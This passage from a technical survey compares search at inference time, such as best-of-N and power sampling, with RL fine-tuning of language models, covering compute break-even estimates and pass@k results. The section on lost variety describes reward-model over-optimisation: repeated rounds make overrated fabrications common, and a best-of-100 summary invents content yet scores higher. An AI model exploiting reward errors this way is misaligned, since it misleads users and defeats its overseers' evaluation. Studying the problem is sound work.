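Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into training methods. Let p be the policy's chance of solving a problem with one answer. If the checker makes no mistakes, a small increase in p raises the chance that best-of-N solves the problem by N(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ times as much. With N = 32, this factor is about 23 when p is 1% and almost zero when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and does little to make the policy more consistent on those it already solves half the time.

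They tested the methods on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Training the smaller model for best-of-N raised the share of MATH problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 60.0% to 67.0%. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. That drop is only three of HumanEval's 164 problems, but ordinary reinforcement learning also slightly lowered the MATH result.

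These figures assume a perfect verifier. When a learned verifier chose among 32 answers, the untrained model's accuracy on MATH was 26.8%, so the verifier chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems where at least one of the 32 was correct. Training with the same verifier raised this accuracy to 30.8%. It raised single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%, nearly as high as the untrained model had reached with 32 answers. Training with the true reward helped less when the verifier made the final choice, which suggests that the policy should be trained with the same scorer that will later choose among its answers.

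*InfAlign* applies the same idea to human preferences. It trains with PPO on a transformed version of the answer's rank u, such as exp(10u). With exp(10u), moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 95 times as much as moving it from the bottom to the median. BOND's log u instead gives the most weight to avoiding bad answers, because the model returns only one answer, whereas best-of-N can discard bad candidates. With best-of-4, InfAlign's win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries, as measured by a larger reward model.

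### Lost variety and repeated reward errors

Each round of imitation makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves the next search fewer alternatives. Useful skills can disappear along with poor answers, as Llama 2's trouble with rhymes shows. Raising the sampling temperature restores some variety. For a version of Llama 2-Chat trained with RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, and Meta had to readjust it as training progressed. But higher temperatures produce more bad answers, and Chow and colleagues found that their verifier sometimes selected them.

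Repeated rounds can also make rare answers that the reward model overrates common. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 was an overrated fabrication, a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-4 writes a fabrication about 0.4% of the time. After five rounds, which are equivalent to best-of-1,024, it does so 64% of the time. Limiting N in each round therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation if the number of rounds is unlimited.

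An example from Amini and colleagues shows the kind of answer that imitation could reinforce. A Reddit user describes evenings spent watching series and playing games with her boyfriend. The best-of-100 summary adds "having sex", which the post never mentions, and stops mid-sentence. It still scored 7.14 under the larger reward model used for evaluation, compared with 5.83 for an accurate summary from the SFT policy.

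Meta tried to limit such errors by collecting new comparisons of answers from its latest models before each round. It also tracked scores from a second reward model, trained on public datasets, and did not see them diverge from its main reward models' scores. This check would miss any mistake the reward models shared.

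## Search, resets and plain policy optimisation at equal compute

Training a model to imitate its own search shifts compute from use to training. This saves compute overall if the model writes enough answers, because the training happens once, while search would have to run for every answer. Resets affect only the compute used in training, which they can increase or reduce.

### A break-even calculation

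By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 × 10¹² operations to write a 500-token answer, and a reward model of the same size needs the same number to score it. Best-of-16 search writes and scores 16 answers, which takes about 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ more than writing a single answer without scoring it.

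Suppose that training the same model takes 10²⁰ operations. That is enough for roughly two million rollouts if each one requires generating an answer, scoring it, passing it through the SFT policy for the KL penalty, and making an update that takes three times as many operations as a forward pass over the answer. Best-of-16 takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per answer, so after 400,000 answers it has used as much compute as the training run. A service that generates a million answers a day reaches that number in under ten hours. For a researcher who needs 5,000 answers, search uses about 1% as much compute as training.

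The break-even point is about 1.8 million answers for best-of-4 and just under 100,000 for best-of-64. Resets can also lower it. PrefixRL reached its baseline's training accuracy with about half the compute, and a saving of that size would bring the break-even point for best-of-16 down to 200,000.

The calculation assumes that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of 16 from the untrained one. If it is worse, the calculation only gives the extra compute needed to get the better answers. Developers can also use compute for both, by training the model and then searching with it.

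The estimate also leaves out generation time. A graphics processor generating one answer spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and 16 answers generated together can share each read, so best-of-16 may take little longer than a single answer on a lightly loaded server. If the server is already batching requests from many users, the extra answers take capacity from those requests. The estimate also omits failed training runs and trials of different settings, which can use more compute than the final run.

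Few experiments count both training and inference compute. PrefixRL's comparison is among the fairest for training, since it includes the compute used to find the correct answers that are cut into prefixes. SRPO and the methods it was compared with had the same number of rollouts per prompt, but SRPO took about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO. The best-of-8 results for RLGF compare the models fairly with each other, since every model had eight samples, but a win for best-of-8 over a single summary doesn't show which is better at equal compute.

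### Whether training adds answers or concentrates probability

Search and training are substitutes only if training mostly makes a model choose answers it could already write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this. The paper measured pass@k, the success rate within k attempts, for base models and for the same models after reinforcement learning.

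The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

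A model that tries a problem hundreds of times may reach the right number through bad reasoning, which could inflate the base models' results. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

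Their stronger claim, that every line of reasoning in the trained model already exists in the base model, has less support. It rests partly on the base model assigning high probability to the trained model's solutions, which they checked on two problems. On a 2024 competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. But a limited number of attempts can't show everything a model can write.

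Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar crossover with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from the AIME competition:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

However, the trained model uses about twice as much compute per attempt, because its answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. At equal token counts, the two models already perform equally well when the trained model makes 64 attempts and the base model makes 128. Comparisons by number of attempts, including those of Yue and colleagues, therefore favour whichever model writes longer answers.

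At the other end of the table, one answer from the trained model solves about as many problems as four from the base model, with half the tokens and no need for anyone to pick out the correct answer. Pass@k amounts to search with a perfect checker. No such checker exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so good answers among the base model's samples are much less useful there.

### Replies that widen the set of solvable problems

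*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of work with more optimistic findings. Some studies judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, and find that training encourages correct reasoning. Others report that longer, carefully controlled training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

Their own method starts by sampling up to 256 answers to each problem, three times over, to find which problems the model solves rarely or never. It picks 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then runs GRPO on a suitably hard part of the training set. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

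This result is compatible with the original finding, because the new solutions came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning a model on the output of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, raised its success rate at every number of attempts. The curriculum result also suggests that a small amount of outside help can be enough if it is aimed at the right problems. Finding those problems takes up to 768 answers per problem in each round, and a comparison at equal compute would have to count those answers as part of training.

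### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If training only concentrates probability on answers that were already likely under the base model, it should be possible to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from what they call the power distribution, in which the base model's probability for each complete answer is raised to a power α, usually 4, and rescaled. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no reward model because it relies only on the base model's own probabilities.

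Lowering the sampling temperature is similar to sampling from the power distribution, but it sharpens one token at a time. The power distribution sharpens complete answers, so it favours an opening with one very likely continuation over an opening with many less likely ones. If opening A leads to one answer with probability 0.4 and opening B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each, sharpening the choice of opening with α = 4 raises B's probability from 60% to 84%. Sharpening the complete answers gives A's answer a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B's three answers a total weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so the power distribution picks A 84% of the time.

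Nobody can compute the rescaling constant, so Karan and Du used a sampling method that needs only ratios:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on how likely it is compared with the old one under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each version.
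4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

Step 2 is a reset to the model's own partial answer, made while answering instead of during training.

The table compares power sampling with GRPO, which Karan and Du ran on competition mathematics. MATH500 tests mathematics, HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges general helpfulness, and the score is a win rate adjusted for length.

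| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.05 |
| with low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.29 |
| with power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.59 |
| trained with GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% | 14.82 |
| with low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% | 18.15 |
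| with power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 17.65 |
| trained with GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 16.74 |

For Qwen, power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which GRPO had not trained on. Its largest lead was nearly 60 points, on HumanEval with Phi. That lead overstates its advantage because Phi's GRPO run went badly, barely improving its mathematics and leaving its programming worse than before training. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute, accounts for more than half of Qwen's gain on MATH500.

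### What sharpening costs

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average answer of 679 tokens. Their formula is an approximation for answers with many blocks, and it omits the first draft. This answer has only four blocks, and counting them individually gives about 14 times. By the same count, a 500-token answer from the 8-billion-parameter model above would take nearly 12 times the usual compute. Power sampling would then match the compute of the 10²⁰-operation training run after about 1.2 million answers. Best-of-16 would do so sooner because it generates more tokens and also runs a reward model.

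They also describe the compute for power sampling as roughly that of one epoch of GRPO, meaning one pass through a training set of the same size with eight rollouts per problem. This comparison is unfair because it leaves out the compute for GRPO's updates and compares training, which happens once, with answering a single set of questions. Answering twice as many questions would double the compute for power sampling but leave the compute for training unchanged.

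The total number of tokens grows with the square of an answer's length when the block size is fixed. The rewrites also must run one after another, so the user waits for all of them. *Power-SMC* (2026) addresses this delay by generating many answers in parallel, and it matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites mainly from points where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

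A simpler search may do as well as a more complex one. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), a version of best-of-N outscored Power-SMC on GPQA for every model tested. With a Qwen base model, for instance, it scored 32.2% against 28.0%. Sharpening helped most when the model was already good at the task, as one would expect of a method that favours outputs the model already considers likely.

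Sharpening can also make further search less effective. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that sharpened samples are more alike, which limits best-of-N and can make a majority vote pick a wrong answer. Karan and Du saw no such loss on MATH500, where power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1.

### Where the trained model differs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sharpening explains the gain from training on harder problems. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO across three models. In Karan and Du's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 86%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues measured gains from a base model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's share falls to 70% when gains are measured from low-temperature sampling.

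On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always picking the most likely token. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because repeated text is easy to predict and so gets a high probability. The poor result wasn't due to a small budget, since with the settings used, an answer of the maximum length of 8,192 tokens takes more than 40 times the usual number of tokens.

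Zhang and colleagues then generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of tokens, yet recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, raising accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. Some of the gain came from the word "Alright", which the trained model nearly always opens with. Forcing the base model to start with it raised accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's own most likely token at the later points of disagreement raised accuracy to only 14.7%.

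The tokens that helped were not the base model's top-ranked ones, so training did more than make its top-ranked tokens more likely. The helpful tokens are also hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%.

With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. But the mixture runs both models for every token, so the trained model could make about 490 attempts with the same compute. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training needlessly reduces variety than that mixing models uses compute well.

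### When judging is easier than writing

Verifiable rewards bring in information from outside the model. In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and developers could train the policy on the same comparisons directly, as DPO does. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why using a reward model should help at all, since new samples from the policy contain no new human judgements. They prove that both routes end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

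In experiments with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. Both used the same data, starting point and training method. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The gap stayed about the same when both had less data. Even a policy already trained with DPO improved further when a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked its new samples.

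Swamy and colleagues' explanation for this is that a rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a rule for writing one, and so take fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning is then limited to policies that are best under some simple rule, a far smaller set than all possible policies.

They tested the explanation by making summaries about as easy to write as to judge. When they limited summaries to two words, online training added at most about one point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training added nothing in this test. The two-word test is weaker evidence, because such short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve.

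The experiment matched data and training steps but not compute. By the operation count above, each online step takes about seven times as much compute as an ordinary DPO step, because it generates and scores 25 summaries, if the reward model is as large as the policy. A second pass over the human comparisons did not close the gap, so the extra updates alone do not explain the result.

Search depends on the same gap, because best-of-N turns an ability to judge answers into better answers. If judging is as hard to learn as writing, neither search nor online training should do much better than fitting the comparisons directly. The reward model can also be small when judging is easier. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among N summaries almost as well as one of equal size. In the break-even example, a reward model of negligible size would halve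 the compute needed for best-of-16, so it would take about 830,000 answers to use as much compute as the training run.

The argument is less favourable to search over partial answers. To score a prefix, a value function has to predict how the answer will continue, and Swamy and colleagues point out that knowing the exact value of every next token amounts to knowing the best policy. Learning these values is therefore as hard as learning that policy. This fits the results of Mudgal and colleagues, whose value functions judged even complete answers less accurately than their reward model did.

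### One exploration method at use and in training

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, applied one idea on both sides of the bill. They wanted a model's attempts at a problem to differ in substance, so they measured novelty with the model's internal representation, a list of numbers that it computes for each token. Averaging over an answer's tokens gives a vector h, and the novelty of a new answer is

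h⊤Σ⁻¹h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼ⊤ over the earlier answers

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. Suppose vectors have two components, λ is 1, and five earlier answers all have the vector (1, 0). Another answer with that vector has a novelty of 1/6, while an answer with the vector (0, 1) has a novelty of 1.

At inference time, the method samples a large pool of answers and repeatedly picks the most novel one to check. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The method helped most on hard problems. Weak models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their representations are less informative.

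Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty rule reduces the number of checks but not the compute. In a protein design test, random selection had to check 240 sequences on average before finding a plausible one, while the novelty rule needed fewer than seven. But the rule chose from a pool of 2,048 sequences, so it required generating over eight times as many as random selection did. This is worthwhile if each check requires laboratory work, although in this test a structure-prediction model did the checking. When a check is a quick comparison with a known answer, it is better to check every sample.

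The training method adds a novelty bonus to the GRPO reward for each answer, based on a comparison with the other answers in its group. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as ordinary GRPO did in 256. This is closer to a true saving of compute, since the trained model samples in the usual way and the bonus uses the model's own representations. But it benefits only people who draw many samples, and with few attempts the bonus sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

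On MATH problems, the new model's answers were less likely under the base model than GRPO's were, so the training did more than reinforce answers the base model already favoured. In RLHF, the same bonus would push the policy towards unfamiliar answers, where a learned reward model is least reliable. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without a verifiable reward while keeping the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.
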